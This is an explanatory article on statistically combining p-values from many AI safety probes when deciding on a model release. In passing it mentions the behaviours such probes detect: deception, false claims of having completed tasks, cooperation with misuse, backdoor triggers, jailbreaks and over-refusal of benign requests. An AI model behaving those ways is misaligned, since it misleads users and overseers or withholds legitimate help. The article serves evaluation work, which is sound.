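# Adaptive Fisher combination of p-values across many AI safety probes

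## Many probes, one decision

Adaptive Fisher combination is a statistical method for drawing a single conclusion from many separate tests. It takes the p-value from each test, determines how many of the smallest ones to combine, and produces one p-value for the whole set. Statisticians developed it for genetics, where researchers often have dozens of weak results and don't know how many reflect real effects. Evaluators of AI models have much the same problem.

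Suppose a developer runs 100 safety checks on a new version of a language model and on the version already in use. One check counts how often the model helps with a fraudulent request. Another uses a second model to rate transcripts for flattery, and a third uses a classifier to look for signs of deception in the model's internal activations. The new version may have a fault that shows on a single check, it may be slightly worse on most of them, or nothing may have changed. The developer has to decide whether to hold the release without knowing which of these is true.

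The word *probe* will cover any such scored check, whether a behavioural test, a judge's rating of transcripts or a classifier on activations. Large suites of probes are already routine. Anthropic described one in its September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for its models Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. For each model under study, investigator models ran about 4,100 sessions built from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, and a judge model scored the transcripts on about sixty dimensions, from sycophancy to help with biological weapons. The card shows each average with its own 95% confidence interval. The results were mixed. Mythos 5.1 cooperated slightly more with misuse than Claude Opus 5 did, but it invented inputs less often than earlier models. A reader who wants to know whether anything got worse overall has to weigh about sixty separate results.

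### What the evaluator is testing

A *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For a single probe in the release example, the null hypothesis is that the new version behaves as the old one does. A p-value of 0.03 on the fraud probe means that the scores of two versions that behave identically would differ by at least this much in 3% of repetitions. It does not mean, as people often assume, that the model has a 3% chance of being unchanged. When the null hypothesis holds and the scores are continuous, the p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Everything below depends on this uniformity.

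The *global null* is the hypothesis that the true effects θ₁ to θ_K on all K probes in the suite are zero. The alternative is that at least one is nonzero. *An adaptively weighted statistic for detecting differential gene expression* (Li and Tseng, 2011) distinguishes this alternative from a stricter one, under which every effect is nonzero. A biologist looking for a marker that holds up in every laboratory wants the stricter version, but a release decision needs the "at least one" version, since one real fault may be reason enough to stop the release.

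Any rule for making that decision has a *false-alarm rate* and a *power*. The false-alarm rate, which statisticians call the type I error rate, is how often the rule rejects the global null when the global null is true. Power is how often the rule rejects the global null when a given real effect is present, so it depends on how large the effect is and, for a suite of probes, on how many probes it affects.

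A real effect is a *sparse signal* if it appears on few of the probes and a *dense signal* if it appears on many, with no sharp border between the two. In *Adaptive Fisher method detects dense and sparse signals in association analysis*, Cai, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated sets of genetic variants in which 2% had an effect in the sparse case and 20% in the dense case, equivalent to 2 and 20 out of 100 probes. Anthropic's system card shows what looks like a sparse change. On MASK, a benchmark of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate than the Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview, although the behavioural audit found it somewhat more honest than its predecessors. An evaluator who left MASK out of the suite would have missed the drop, and one who averaged it with the other results might have missed it too.

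### Reading the probes one at a time

If an evaluator flags every probe whose p-value falls below 0.05, the false-alarm rate is 5% on each probe, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of probes. With 100 independent probes and nothing wrong on any of them, that chance is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. With 60 probes, it is 95%.

A rule that almost always raises the alarm is useless, so people stop obeying it. An evaluator who knows that 100 null probes produce five hits (p-values below 0.05) on average will dismiss five or six, even if the sixth comes from a real fault. Counting the hits works better. If the 100 null probes are independent, they produce ten or more hits only 2.8% of the time, so "ten hits or more" is a legitimate test with a known false-alarm rate. But the count treats a p-value of 0.049 the same as one of 0.000001, so a severe fault on one probe adds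 only one to the count.

### The smallest p-value, or all of them

Statisticians had two better answers by the early 1930s. The older is the *minimum-p test*, which Li and Tseng trace to Tippett in 1931. It uses only the smallest p-value in the suite and corrects it for the number of probes. The correction follows from the same arithmetic as the 99.4%. If K independent p-values are uniform, the chance that the smallest is at or below some value t is 1 − (1 − t)^K. Setting t to the observed minimum gives the p-value for the suite. The documentation of SciPy's *combine_pvalues*, a widely used Python routine for combining p-values, includes a warning that the minimum is not itself the combined p-value. With 100 probes, a smallest p-value of 0.01, which would look impressive alone, becomes 0.63. For the suite's p-value to be 0.05, the smallest p-value must be about 0.0005. The Bonferroni correction,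 which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, gives nearly the same threshold.

*Fisher's method*, which dates from 1932, uses every p-value. The statistic is

T = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_K).

Small p-values have large negative logarithms, so strong results increase the sum. The factor of 2 is convenient because −2 ln p follows a chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom when p is uniform between 0 and 1. The sum of independent chi-square variables is also chi-square, and their degrees of freedom add. So if the K p-values are independent and uniform under the global null, T follows a chi-square distribution with 2K degrees of freedom. For 100 probes, that distribution has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20, and the evaluator rejects the global null at the 5% level when T exceeds 234.

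The two tests can give very different results on the same data. Suppose one probe out of 100 has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other 99 each contribute 2 to Fisher's sum, which is their average under the null. The sum is then 216, well short of the 5% threshold of 234, and the combined p-value is about 0.20. The minimum-p test gives 0.01. If instead all 100 probes have a p-value of 0.3, which would be unremarkable for any single probe, Fisher's sum is 241 and the combined p-value is 0.026, while the minimum-p test gives almost exactly 1.

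Liang, Wang and colleagues (2016) explain the pattern in *An Adaptive Fisher's Combination Method for Joint Analysis of Multiple Phenotypes*. Fisher's sum includes a lot of noise when an effect touches only one or a few measurements, while the minimum p-value discards information when the effect touches most of them. The noise is a practical concern for safety suites. Anthropic's judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. Scoring this broadly catches unexpected problems, but it also fills the suite with probes that will carry no signal for most faults.

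*Adaptively Integrative Association between Multivariate Phenotypes and Transcriptomic Data for Complex Diseases* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives a smaller example that shows what information the sum loses. One set of three probes has p-values of 0.001, 1 and 1, while each probe in a second set of three has a p-value of 0.1.

| p-values | Fisher's statistic | Fisher's combined p-value | Minimum-p combined p-value |
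|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 1, 1 | 13.8 | 0.032 | 0.003 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 13.8 | 0.032 | 0.27 |

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the p-values, and both products are 0.001. Fisher's method therefore cannot distinguish one strong result and two null results from three weak results that agree. The single strong result suggests a specific fault, perhaps one dangerous behaviour that appeared in training, while the three weak results suggest a mild general drift. The minimum-p test separates the two patterns, but only because it misses the drift.

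Researchers have already proposed both approaches for language models. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) tried to detect when a company changes a model without telling customers, who can reach it only through an online interface. They had models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, scored the texts on features such as sentiment and lexical diversity, and compared the distribution of each feature between two batches of text. To get one decision from many features, they proposed Fisher's method and a Bonferroni rule, which declares a change if any single feature falls below the corrected threshold. Simple text features distinguished the models, which is encouraging for the general approach, but several of the models differed widely in size and capability. A safety evaluator may be looking for a much narrower change between two otherwise nearly identical versions.

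The best test depends on which kind of fault is present, and nobody knows that before a release. *TFisher Tests* (2018), a theoretical study of weighted and truncated versions of Fisher's sum, supports putting more weight on the smallest p-values when signals are sparse and strong, and weighting p-values more evenly when signals are dense and weak. Running both tests and reporting the worse result raises the false-alarm rate unless the analyst corrects for the choice.

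### Where the adaptive version came from

The *adaptive Fisher test* makes that choice from the data. It adds up the negative logarithms of the k smallest p-values for every k, takes the most significant sum and corrects for having chosen it. Li and Tseng proposed the idea in 2011 for combining gene-expression studies, which measure how active thousands of genes are in a tissue. One of their data sets compared brown fat, liver and heart tissue from mice with and without a metabolic defect. A gene might respond to the defect in all three tissues or in just one, and nobody knew beforehand which genes would do which. Their method gave each study a weight of 0 or 1 and used the weighting that produced the most significant result. The "adaptive rank truncated product" of Yu and colleagues, as *Comparison of Methods for Competitive Tests of Pathway Analysis* describes it, also picks the number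 of top-ranked results that minimises the p-value. Fang, Chang and Tseng (2022), in *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals*, say this family of methods was motivated by the fact that Fisher's sum performs poorly when only a small share of the p-values carry signal, say two out of ten.

Researchers then applied the method to genetic association studies. Liang and colleagues tested one genetic variant at a time against several traits, and applied the test to seven measures of chronic lung disease in 5,430 people. Cai and colleagues instead tested one trait against a set of up to 500 variants. Their setting is closer to a probe suite because the set is large and the proportion of affected members is unknown. By contrast, Li and Tseng's original search over weightings was meant for about ten studies or fewer. No one appears to have published an application of the adaptive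 version to AI safety probes, so the measured evidence for it comes from genetics, and the case for using it on a probe suite is inferred from that evidence and from calculation.

### Two assumptions that probe suites strain

The chi-square distribution for Fisher's sum and the correction for the minimum-p test both require independent probes, a condition Dima and colleagues state for Fisher's method. Independence is hard to achieve when all the scores come from the same texts. In Anthropic's audit, the judge rates one transcript for user deception, important omissions and false claims of having completed a task, and a single lie about unfinished work could raise all three scores. Fisher's sum would then count the same evidence three times. With three identical probes, a p-value of 0.05 becomes a combined p-value of 0.006, even though the second and third probes add no information.

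Dependence between samples is a separate problem that affects each p-value before they are combined. The 4,100 sessions in the audit came from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, because two investigator models each ran the conversation scenarios once. Two sessions that start from the same scenario may well turn out alike. An analyst who treats them as independent can overstate how precisely the suite has measured the model and get p-values that are too small on many probes at once, and Fisher's method adds those errors together.

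## Turning each probe into a p-value

A p-value is defined relative to a particular null hypothesis. In the release example, the null for every probe was that the new version behaves as the old one does. That null is a natural choice but often the wrong one for safety work, and there are two others.

### Three null hypotheses

The *same-as-reference null* is the hypothesis that the new model behaves like one named model, usually the version already in use. The evaluator sends the same prompts to both models, scores the responses in the same way and compares the scores prompt by prompt. If the models behave alike, their labels are interchangeable. A permutation test can therefore swap the two labels at random within each prompt, thousands of times, and count how often the shuffled data show a difference at least as large as the real one. A rejection means only that the models differ on that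 probe. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) similarly compares several models' responses with GPT-4's, and notes that whether a difference is good or bad depends on the use. For example, a developer may want the model to behave differently after retraining.

The old and new models have to be tested under the same conditions as well as on the same prompts. Gringras (2026, *Safety Under Scaffolding*) found that switching the same benchmark questions between multiple-choice and open-ended form changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. An evaluator who takes the old model's scores from a table made with another format will probably detect a difference caused by the format.

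The *tolerance null* holds that the new model misbehaves at a rate no higher than a stated limit, such as 1 response in 1,000. Testing it requires no second model. If x of n independent responses misbehave, the p-value is the probability that a binomial variable with n trials and a success probability equal to the limit is at least x. Rejecting the null means concluding that the model exceeds the limit, which is close to what a safety evaluator wants to know, but someone has to justify the choice of limit.

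Very little data can raise this alarm. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, one misbehaving response out of 50 gives a p-value of 0.049. Showing that a rate is *below* the limit takes far more data. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact test for that opposite claim and shows that supporting it requires more than ln α / ln(1 − τ) responses, where τ is the limit and α the accepted error rate. For a limit of 1 in 1,000 and an error rate of 5%, that means at least 2,995 responses, even if none of them fails.

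The *typical-model null* is the hypothesis that the new model is an ordinary member of a set of reference models believed safe. The evaluator needs every reference model's score on every probe. If b of the m reference models score at least as badly as the new one on a probe, that probe's p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). Statisticians call this a conformal p-value, and it is valid if the new model is exchangeable with the reference models, meaning that every ordering of the m + 1 scores is equally likely. Rejecting the null means that the new model is unusual, but it may still be safe.

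Exchangeability is a strong assumption. *CBD* (2023), a method for finding backdoors (hidden triggers that change a classifier's output), compares a suspect classifier with a few benign classifiers that the defender trains. The defender has little training data, while the classifiers under inspection were usually trained on much more, so even benign ones are likely to follow a different distribution from the reference set. Outliers in the reference set can also push the detection threshold too high. A reference set of older language models may likewise fail to match a new, more capable model, and reference models derived from one another provide less information than the same number of independent models.

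According to *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), Fisher's method fails when it combines conformal p-values for several test points that share one reference set. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that these p-values are dependent because the reference set fixes the map from scores to p-values, so an unusual reference set distorts all the p-values together. This would affect an evaluator who combines p-values from ten checkpoints of a model on one probe. It doesn't by itself affect tests of one model on many probes, because each probe has its own column of reference scores, but the problem returns if those columns are correlated across models.

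An evaluator can use different kinds of null for different probes in a suite, such as a fixed limit for help with weapons and a comparison with the old version for flattery. The global null is then that every probe's null holds.

### Every new version differs somewhere

The same-as-reference null is almost certainly false for any new version of a model, whether or not the version is safe. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) builds a test from the probabilities that a model assigns to its next token. The test requests only one token of output per query and can detect a single step of fine-tuning. It is excellent for catching a provider who quietly swaps models, but as a safety test it would stop every release, including safe ones.

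Large samples can also make negligible differences in ordinary scores statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, used more than eleven thousand paired trials. With that many, even an effect far too small to matter can be statistically significant. Gringras ran 60,112 scored evaluations of six models inside different scaffolds, the software that wraps a model for use as an agent. Two of the three scaffolds lowered pooled safety by 0.8 points. Both drops were statistically significant but fell within the 2-point margin that Gringras had registered in advance as too small to matter.

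Combining probes makes this worse. Suppose the old version misbehaves on 5% of responses and the new one on 5.3%, on each of 100 independent probes with 1,000 responses per model per probe. A one-sided test on a single probe flags the change about 9% of the time. Fisher's method over all 100 flags it roughly 85% of the time.

Each probe should test only for an increase in misbehaviour, and its null hypothesis should allow a tolerable increase. Let D be the true rise in the misbehaviour rate from the old model to the new one, and let ε be the largest rise the evaluator would accept. The null hypothesis is then D ≤ ε, and for large samples we get the p-value by comparing (observed rise − ε) / standard error with a standard normal distribution. Suppose the new model alone misbehaves on 550 of 10,000 paired prompts and the old model alone on 450. Without a tolerance, the one-sided p-value for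 this one-point rise is 0.0009. With a tolerance of 2 points, it exceeds 0.99. With the same tolerance, a five-point rise on only 1,000 prompts (75 against 25) still gives a p-value of about 0.001.

Simple label-swapping no longer works here, because the two models differ by ε at the edge of the null. The usual substitute is the normal approximation. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, warn that such approximations don't guarantee the error rate in finite samples, and they offer a version based on Hoeffding's inequality that does. This version has less power, and gives a p-value of 0.64 for the five-point rise.

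*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends declaring the margin ε before seeing the data and basing it on a substantive criterion or a known noise floor, not a round number. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points for comparisons of accuracy, partly because its paired comparisons could not resolve smaller differences, and advises a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than a review. Choosing the margin after seeing the data requires a method designed for that, such as the one in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026), which uses e-values (non-negative measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under the null).

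In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) tried basing the tolerance on a change that users already accept. They measured how far the distribution of toxicity scores moved when they changed only the sampling settings of Llama 3, an open-weight model, and used that distance as ε. Their test then flagged all five versions that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, in every repetition. Fine-tuning had raised average toxicity, so these weren't false alarms, but the detections disappeared at much larger tolerances. A probe suite needs tolerances for several behaviours at once, and Richter and colleagues say that how to set them is still unexplored.

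Tolerances also change how the probes combine. If ε is two standard errors and the model hasn't changed, most p-values are close to 1, and each probe adds about 0.2 to Fisher's sum instead of 2. A hundred such probes add up to about 20, so one faulty probe would need a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁶ to bring the sum above the threshold of 234. One-sided p-values have a similar effect when the new version has improved on most probes. With tolerances, this is a good reason to prefer the minimum-p test, which ignores the large p-values, or the adaptive test, which can leave them out, to plain Fisher.

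When a test of this kind finds no harm, that is not evidence that none exists. Zhang and colleagues simulated a model update evaluated on 32 slices, their word for the tasks, languages or customer groups on which a model must not get worse. On one slice, performance dropped by 0.022, just over the tolerance of 0.02. Each slice had 512 paired examples. A rule that released the update unless some slice showed significant harm released it in 99.7% of trials. A rule that required positive evidence of acceptable performance on every slice released it in 2.6%. Hardly any test would have caught such a small excess, but the first rule sets no limit on the probability of releasing a harmful update, and noisier data make release more likely.

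The stricter rule reverses each null, so that a small p-value is evidence of safety, and then uses the *largest* p-value in the suite. It needs no correction for the number of slices, though its power falls as slices are added. In Zhang and colleagues' trials on images of digits, there was never enough data for the rule to approve an update. Fisher's method and its adaptive version can't replace this rule, because with the nulls reversed they would only show that at least one probe is safe.

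### When both directions are bad

A one-sided test requires specifying which direction is worse, but a change in refusal rate can be harmful in either direction. Too few refusals can help criminals, while too many make a model useless to a nurse asking about overdoses. Existing benchmarks cover these problems separately. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) draws on SORRY-Bench, whose 450 base prompts are clearly harmful, and on OR-Bench, whose prompts seem toxic but are benign. The natural solution is to use two probes, each with its own tolerance, to test for a fall in refusals of harmful prompts and a rise in refusals of benign ones.

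Averaging two probes into one score would let a change in one cancel a change in the other. Gringras found such a cancellation between models. One scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse on a set of sycophancy questions and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better, but the pooled figures hid the difference.

Some probes can't be split, such as a set of borderline medical questions where the right refusal rate is somewhere in the middle. The evaluator can then set a lower and an upper limit, compute a one-sided p-value against each, and double the smaller (up to a maximum of 1). Doubling reduces the probe's contribution to Fisher's sum by 2 ln 2, or about 1.4. It also discards the direction of the drift, so the test can't distinguish a suite in which every probe drifts the same way from one in which half drift each way. A directed version of the adaptive test recovers some of what is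 lost.

### Rare events

Serious misbehaviour is rare, so its counts are small and can take only a few values. The p-value can therefore take only a few values too, so it is not uniform under the null.

The table lists the possible results for an example probe with five independent responses and a tolerated misbehaviour rate of 10%, when the true rate is exactly 10%. The last column shows an adjusted version of −2 ln p.

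| Misbehaving responses | Probability | p-value | −2 ln p | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1.79 | 2.98 |
| 2 | 0.073 | 0.081 | 5.02 | 6.49 |
| 3 | 0.0081 | 0.0086 | 9.52 | 11.19 |
| 4 | 0.00045 | 0.00046 | 15.4 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 23.0 | 25.0 |

An evaluator who rejects at 0.05 needs three misbehaving responses, which happens 0.86% of the time under the null, well below the nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. This conservatism becomes a problem when the probes are combined. Under the null, each probe adds 1.04 to Fisher's sum on average, not 2, so 100 probes total about 104, and the usual threshold of 234 is eight standard deviations higher. If the true misbehaviour rate doubles to 20% on all 100 probes, the sum averages 235, and Fisher's method misses the increase about half the time.

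More prompts don't fix this if the tolerated rate is proportionally lower, because the problem depends on the expected count. With 500 prompts and a tolerated rate of 0.1%, in 61% of cases the p-value is 1, nearly the same share as with five prompts and a tolerated rate of 10%.

An old fix is the *mid-p-value*, which replaces each p-value with the midpoint between it and the next smaller possible value. Two misbehaving responses then give 0.045 instead of 0.081. This removes much of the conservatism but can allow too many false alarms. An evaluator who rejected on that 0.045 would have a false-alarm rate of 8.1% on the single probe. Another fix adds random noise to make the p-value uniform. The same data can then lead to different decisions from one run to the next, which would be hard to defend in a safety audit.

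*Optimal Adjustment and Combination of Independent Discrete p-Values* (Contador and Wu, 2025) adjusts each p-value's contribution to the sum instead. Suppose the observed p-value is F and the next smaller possible value is F′. The paper replaces −2 ln F with the average of −2 ln u over all u between F′ and F. It shows that this choice brings the discrete statistic as close as possible to its continuous counterpart in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The adjusted values in the table average exactly 2 under the null, matching the continuous case.

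The variance of each adjusted term is still too small, at 3.48 instead of the chi-square distribution's 4. Contador and Wu therefore replace the chi-square distribution for the sum with a gamma distribution that has the right mean and variance. For the 100 probes, the threshold becomes about 232. The adjusted sum averages 349 when the misbehaviour rate doubles to 20%, so the test now almost always detects this change, which plain Fisher missed half the time.

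The ratio of the two variances, here 0.87, is also a quick check on whether Fisher's method suits the data. In Contador and Wu's simulations, with up to 100 binomial tests, the methods with the highest ratios had false-alarm rates closest to the stated rates and nearly as much power as the best possible test. For the opposite question, whether the rate is below 10%, the ratio for Fisher's method drops to 0.40, and Contador and Wu recommend Pearson's method, which adds the logarithms of 1 − p.

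The adjustment assumes independent probes, and Contador and Wu derived it for sums over all the tests, not just the k smallest p-values used in the adaptive test. Simulating the null distribution of the whole statistic avoids the chi-square approximation, since the simulated p-values have the same gaps as the real ones.

### The floor on p-values from a reference set

Rank-based p-values are also discrete, and with 134 safe reference models they cannot go below 1/135, or about 0.0074. The new model gets this p-value whenever it scores worse than all of the reference models, whether it is only slightly worse than the worst one or helps with every bioweapons request in the suite.

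A p-value of 0.0074 is respectable evidence on a single probe but weak as the smallest of 100, because the minimum-p test turns it into 0.52. Reaching 0.05 through one probe would take about 1,950 reference models, and that many independently developed safe models may not exist. In Fisher's sum, a probe at the 0.0074 floor contributes 9.8, so it takes about five such probes to reach the threshold if the others are at their null average. The typical-model null is therefore a poor way to find an isolated severe fault, and a suite that relies on it should also test the worst behaviours against fixed limits.

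### Probes that every model passes

Some probes produce almost no small p-values because nearly every model gets nearly full marks. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited HELM Safety, a widely used collection of safety benchmarks, with results for 81 models. Four of its five datasets plausibly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. On three of these, the average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94. Only the fourth, HarmBench, with an average of 0.67, separated the models well enough to analyse item by item.

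If the new and old models both pass everything in a probe, its one-sided p-value is 1. The probe then adds nothing to Fisher's sum but still counts towards the degrees of freedom. If the three saturated datasets all give p-values of 1, Fisher's method rejects at 5% across all four datasets only if HarmBench's p-value is below about 0.0004, compared with 0.013 for the minimum-p test.

Saturated probes are still useful, because a new model that fails a test every other model passes probably has a serious problem. Stewart and colleagues also point out that saturation depends on the models tested, and that an easy dataset may still measure weaker ones. But a saturated probe can't show a small deterioration. An evaluator can replace it with harder items or drop it, provided they decide before seeing the new model's results.

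The audit also helps determine what should count as one probe. HarmBench contains 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set inside a longer scenario and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues found that a statistical model with a separate trait for each type predicted held-out responses better than any model with a single trait. The copyright items differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a text depends mostly on what the language model memorised. A single p-value for HarmBench would make a fault confined to one type harder to detect, so it is better to compute one for each type.

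### The case for a joint model

Some statisticians would object to the whole procedure. Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026) advise against combining p-values where there is an alternative in *VERaiPHY*, their introduction to statistical standards for machine learning in physics, because there is no unique way to do it, two small p-values may reflect quite different discrepancies, and p-values don't in general retain all the information that a full combination needs. They recommend using a joint likelihood, a single model for the probability of all the data together, whenever possible.

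They are right that p-values lose information. A p-value of 0.04 doesn't show whether it came from a large effect in 20 responses or a small one in 20,000. If an evaluator suspects a specific fault, such as a batch of training data that taught the model to flatter its users, and can specify how that fault would move each score, then a joint model of the scores should beat any combination of p-values. In the simplest case, with two fully specified hypotheses, the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no test is more powerful than the likelihood ratio test at the same false-alarm rate.

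But the lemma needs both hypotheses to be specified. A physicist looking for a particular new particle can often simulate what the detector would record if it existed. An evaluator facing an unknown fault can't write down how it would change 100 scores, which is why they run a broad suite. Even a joint model of normal behaviour takes a lot of data. The three-trait model of HarmBench, a single benchmark, has 1,039 fitted quantities, and Stewart and colleagues kept to simpler statistical models partly because 81 AI models, many from the same developers, were too few to support richer ones. P-values also put a binomial count, a judge's rating and a rank on one scale without any model of how they relate.

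Each way of combining p-values favours some alternatives over others, so combining them doesn't entirely remove the need to choose an alternative. One of Contador and Wu's cases applies to red-teaming. Suppose each probe counts the attempts until a jailbreak first succeeds, and a fault makes every attempt more likely to succeed. If the probes are independent and share the same success rate, Pearson's test is the most powerful, not Fisher's.

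## Computing the adaptive Fisher test

Once every probe has a p-value, the evaluator can compute the adaptive Fisher (AF) test. The version that Cai and colleagues described for sets of genetic variants suits a large probe suite and has six steps.

1. Convert each p-value p to R = −ln p. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, and 0.0001 becomes 9.2.
2. Sort the K values of R from largest to smallest.
3. Form the partial sums S₁ to S_K, where S_k adds the k largest values of R, which come from the k smallest p-values.
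4. For each k, find P_k, the probability under the global null of a sum S_k at least as large as the observed one.
5. Take the smallest of these K probabilities as the test statistic T.
6. Find the probability under the global null of a T at least as small as the observed one. This is the p-value for the suite.

S₁ contains only the smallest p-value, so P₁ is the minimum-p result. S_K is half of Fisher's sum, so P_K is the Fisher result. In the earlier suite of 100 probes with one p-value of 0.0001, T is at most the minimum-p result of 0.01. In the suite where every p-value is 0.3, T equals the Fisher result of 0.026.

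Step 4 can't use the ordinary chi-square distribution because the p-values were selected for being small. Under the null each R averages 1, so the R values of ten probes named in advance add up to 10 on average, while those of the ten smallest p-values out of 100 add up to 32.6. *Detecting Weak Signals by Combining Small P-Values in Genetic Association Studies* (Vsevolozhskaya, Hu and Zaykin, 2019) shows how to get the correct distribution for independent probes. Given the (k+1)th smallest p-value, the k smaller ones behave like independent draws from the interval below it. S_k is then a constant plus a gamma variable, and averaging over the possible values of the (k+1)th p-value gives P_k as a single integral.

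Step 6 is harder. *Biomarker Categorization in Transcriptomic Meta-Analysis by Concordant Patterns* notes that Li and Tseng's version of the statistic has no closed-form null distribution, so analysts simulate it. But with only two probes, we can work everything out by hand.

### Two probes, worked exactly

Suppose the two probes are independent. S₁ is the larger of two values of R, and S₂ is their sum. Under the global null,

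P(S₁ ≥ s) = 1 − (1 − e^(−s))²

P(S₂ ≥ s) = e^(−s) (1 + s).

One suite has p-values of 0.012 and 0.60, a strong result and a null result. Another has 0.08 and 0.09, two weak results that agree. The product is 0.0072 in both, so Fisher's method gives them the same combined p-value.

| | 0.012 and 0.60 | 0.08 and 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 4.42 | 2.53 |
| S₂ | 4.93 | 4.93 |
| P₁ (minimum-p) | 0.024 | 0.154 |
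| P₂ (Fisher) | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| T | 0.024 | 0.043 |
| Final p-value | 0.032 | 0.056 |

The final p-value is larger than T because it accounts for T being the smaller of two p-values. An evaluator who skipped step 6 and rejected whenever T was 0.05 or less would have a false-alarm rate of 6.5%, not 5%. With 100 independent probes, the tests at k = 1 and k = 100 alone would give a rate of about 9%, and the 98 sums in between would raise it further.

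To find the correction, picture the two p-values as a point in a square with sides of length 1. Under the global null the point is equally likely to fall anywhere in the square, so the probability that T is at most t is the area of the region where that happens. The region has two overlapping parts:

- P₁ is at most t when the smaller p-value is at most u = 1 − √(1 − t). This gives two strips along the edges of the square, with a combined area of exactly t.
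- P₂ is at most t when the product of the p-values is at most c, where c(1 − ln c) = t. This gives the area under a hyperbola, most of which the strips already cover.

Adding the uncovered piece to the strips gives

P(T ≤ t) = t + [c ln(c/u²) − c + u²].

The term in square brackets is how much the final p-value increases because the test uses Fisher's sum as well as the smallest p-value. For the first suite, t is 0.0239, u is 0.012 and c is 0.0036, so the increase is 0.0081 and the final p-value is 0.032. For the second, t is 0.0427, u is 0.0216 and c is 0.0072, so the increase is 0.0130 and the final p-value is 0.056.

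Setting the whole expression to 0.05 gives a cutoff for T of about 0.038. The adaptive test then rejects the global null if the smaller p-value is below 0.0193 or the product is below 0.0063. Used alone, the minimum-p test rejects if the smaller p-value is below 0.0253, and Fisher's method rejects if the product is below 0.0087. The adaptive test has to be stricter on both criteria because it can reject in two ways.

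For p-values of 0.015 and 0.80, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.065 and misses the signal at the 5% level, while the adaptive test gives 0.040. For 0.07 and 0.08, the minimum-p test gives 0.135 and the adaptive test gives 0.046. But for 0.08 and 0.09, Fisher's method rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level and the adaptive test doesn't. An evaluator who knew that any fault would affect both probes would do better to use Fisher's method.

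### One set of shuffles for both steps

Areas in a square don't help with 100 probes, particularly if the probes are correlated, so Cai and colleagues use a permutation test. For a release comparison, the evaluator shuffles the model labels B times, as for a single probe, and recomputes all K p-values each time. Which labels may be shuffled depends on how the samples were collected, but each shuffle must apply to all the probes together to preserve the correlations between them.

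Steps 4 and 6 can share a single set of shuffles, using a shortcut that Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues describe and credit to Yu and colleagues. Step 4 uses the shuffles to turn each sum into a probability, and step 6 uses them to find how small T tends to be. Without the shortcut, each shuffle in step 6 would need its own set for step 4, so 1,000 shuffles for each step would mean a million in total. *Nonparametric relevance-shifted multiple testing procedures for the analysis of high-dimensional multivariate data* uses a similar shortcut for a different multiple-testing correction.

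The evaluator builds a table with one row for the real data, one row for each of the B shuffles, and one column for each partial sum. The rest is ranking:

- In each column, replace every sum with the share of the B + 1 rows whose sum is at least as large. This gives P_k for every row, real or shuffled.
- In each row, take the smallest entry. This gives T for every row.
- The final p-value is the share of the B + 1 rows whose T is at least as small as that of the real row.

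The same shuffles can be used twice because every row is treated identically. If the global null is true and the labels are interchangeable, the real row is one of B + 1 equivalent rows, so its T is equally likely to have any rank among them. This argument holds only if the table includes the real row. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) likewise shows that adding the unshuffled data to the random permutations makes such a test exact at suitable significance levels.

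The drawback Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues mention is that the computer has to keep the whole table in memory. For 100 probes and 10,000 shuffles, the table holds about a million numbers, which is trivial.

For the same reason, imperfect p-values for the individual probes don't raise the false-alarm rate. Cai and colleagues compute these p-values from a normal approximation and use the same approximation in every shuffle. If it makes one probe's p-values too small, it does so in all the rows, so the ranking remains valid. A bad approximation can still reduce power by giving a probe too much or too little influence.

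### How many shuffles to run

The count always includes the real row, so the final p-value can't fall below 1/(B + 1). With 99 shuffles the minimum is 0.01, however badly the model behaves. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why analysts should not avoid this limit by leaving out the real data. If b of m distinct shuffles are at least as extreme as the real result, the correct p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). Leaving out the real data gives b/m instead, which raises the false-alarm rate to 9.5% with 20 shuffles and a 5% significance level.

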